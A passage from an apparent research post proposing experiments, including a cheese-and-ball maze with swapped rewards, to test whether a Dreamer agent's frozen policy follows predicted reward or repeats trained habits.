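A frozen Dreamer policy can therefore respond to reward only if its observations show it, as in the many Atari games that display the score on the screen. In the office building, a robot that has learned to drive to the dock gets no sign that docking no longer brings reward, unless its camera can see a display of the reward it receives. Even then, it would probably keep going to the dock if docking had been rewarded throughout its training.

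If an engineer added the reward to Dreamer's observations and trained it on levers whose rewards swap, it might learn gwern's behaviour quite easily. To predict the next reward, the world model would have to track which lever has been giving reward. The latent state would then contain this information, and the actor would only have to learn to choose the better lever.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

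Changing a Dreamer agent's predicted reward while leaving everything else alone would show what depends on that prediction. A maze containing a piece of cheese and a ball is enough for this test. Both are placed at random, so neither is associated with a particular corner. The agent gets a reward of 10 for the cheese and nothing for the ball, and it trains until it reliably goes to the cheese.

Then retrain only the reward model, on recorded states with the two rewards swapped. The latent state must stay exactly as it was, because the actor reads it too. For DreamerV3, the experimenters would also have to swap the rewards in the stored experience. The same edited world model can now serve several agents, and the mechanisms already described suggest what each should do:

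| Agent | Goes to at first | Goes to after more training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's actor | cheese | ball |
| Planner with a long search and no critic | ball | no training needed |
| Planner with a short search and the old critic | mostly cheese | ball |
| Dreamer's actor, if only the real reward changes and the reward model stays fixed | cheese | cheese |

The last row applies to the first Dreamer, whose actor and critic learn only from predicted reward. The first and last rows together would show which of the two rewards shapes the policy. A model-free agent that kept training in the changed maze would eventually go to the ball.

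The first entry in the table is only a check, because a frozen actor has to go on choosing the cheese unless the edit has affected the latent state. The informative measurement is how many updates the actor needs before it prefers the ball, whereas a planner that searches far enough needs none. Retraining the actor twice, once with the old critic and once with a fresh one, would show how much of the delay comes from outdated values.

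A frozen actor that keeps going to the cheese might still be planning, with cheese as its own goal. To find out, researchers would have to vary its thinking time and probe and edit its internal activations, as they did for DRC and the maze mouse.

The same comparison could also explain a failure in the original cheese maze. Suppose Dreamer is trained with the cheese in the five-by-five corner region, and its reward model then scores two pictures, one of the mouse on cheese in the middle of a maze and one of the mouse in an empty corner. If the empty corner scores higher, the reward prediction is wrong, and both a planner and the actor may run to the corner because of it. If the cheese scores higher and the actor still runs to the corner, the actor is repeating what it practised. A planner using the same model should then do better, as long as the model also correctly predicts how the mouse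 gets to the cheese.

Another version of the experiment could provide evidence that a stored policy pursues reward. The experimenters would train the actor under many different reward models, including a description of the current one in its input, then freeze the actor and give it a description it had not seen in training. If the actor had only learned a habit for each familiar reward, it would go to one of its old targets. If it went straight to whatever the new reward model rewarded, even if that was unrelated to cheese or balls, it would have learned to use predicted reward as its guide.
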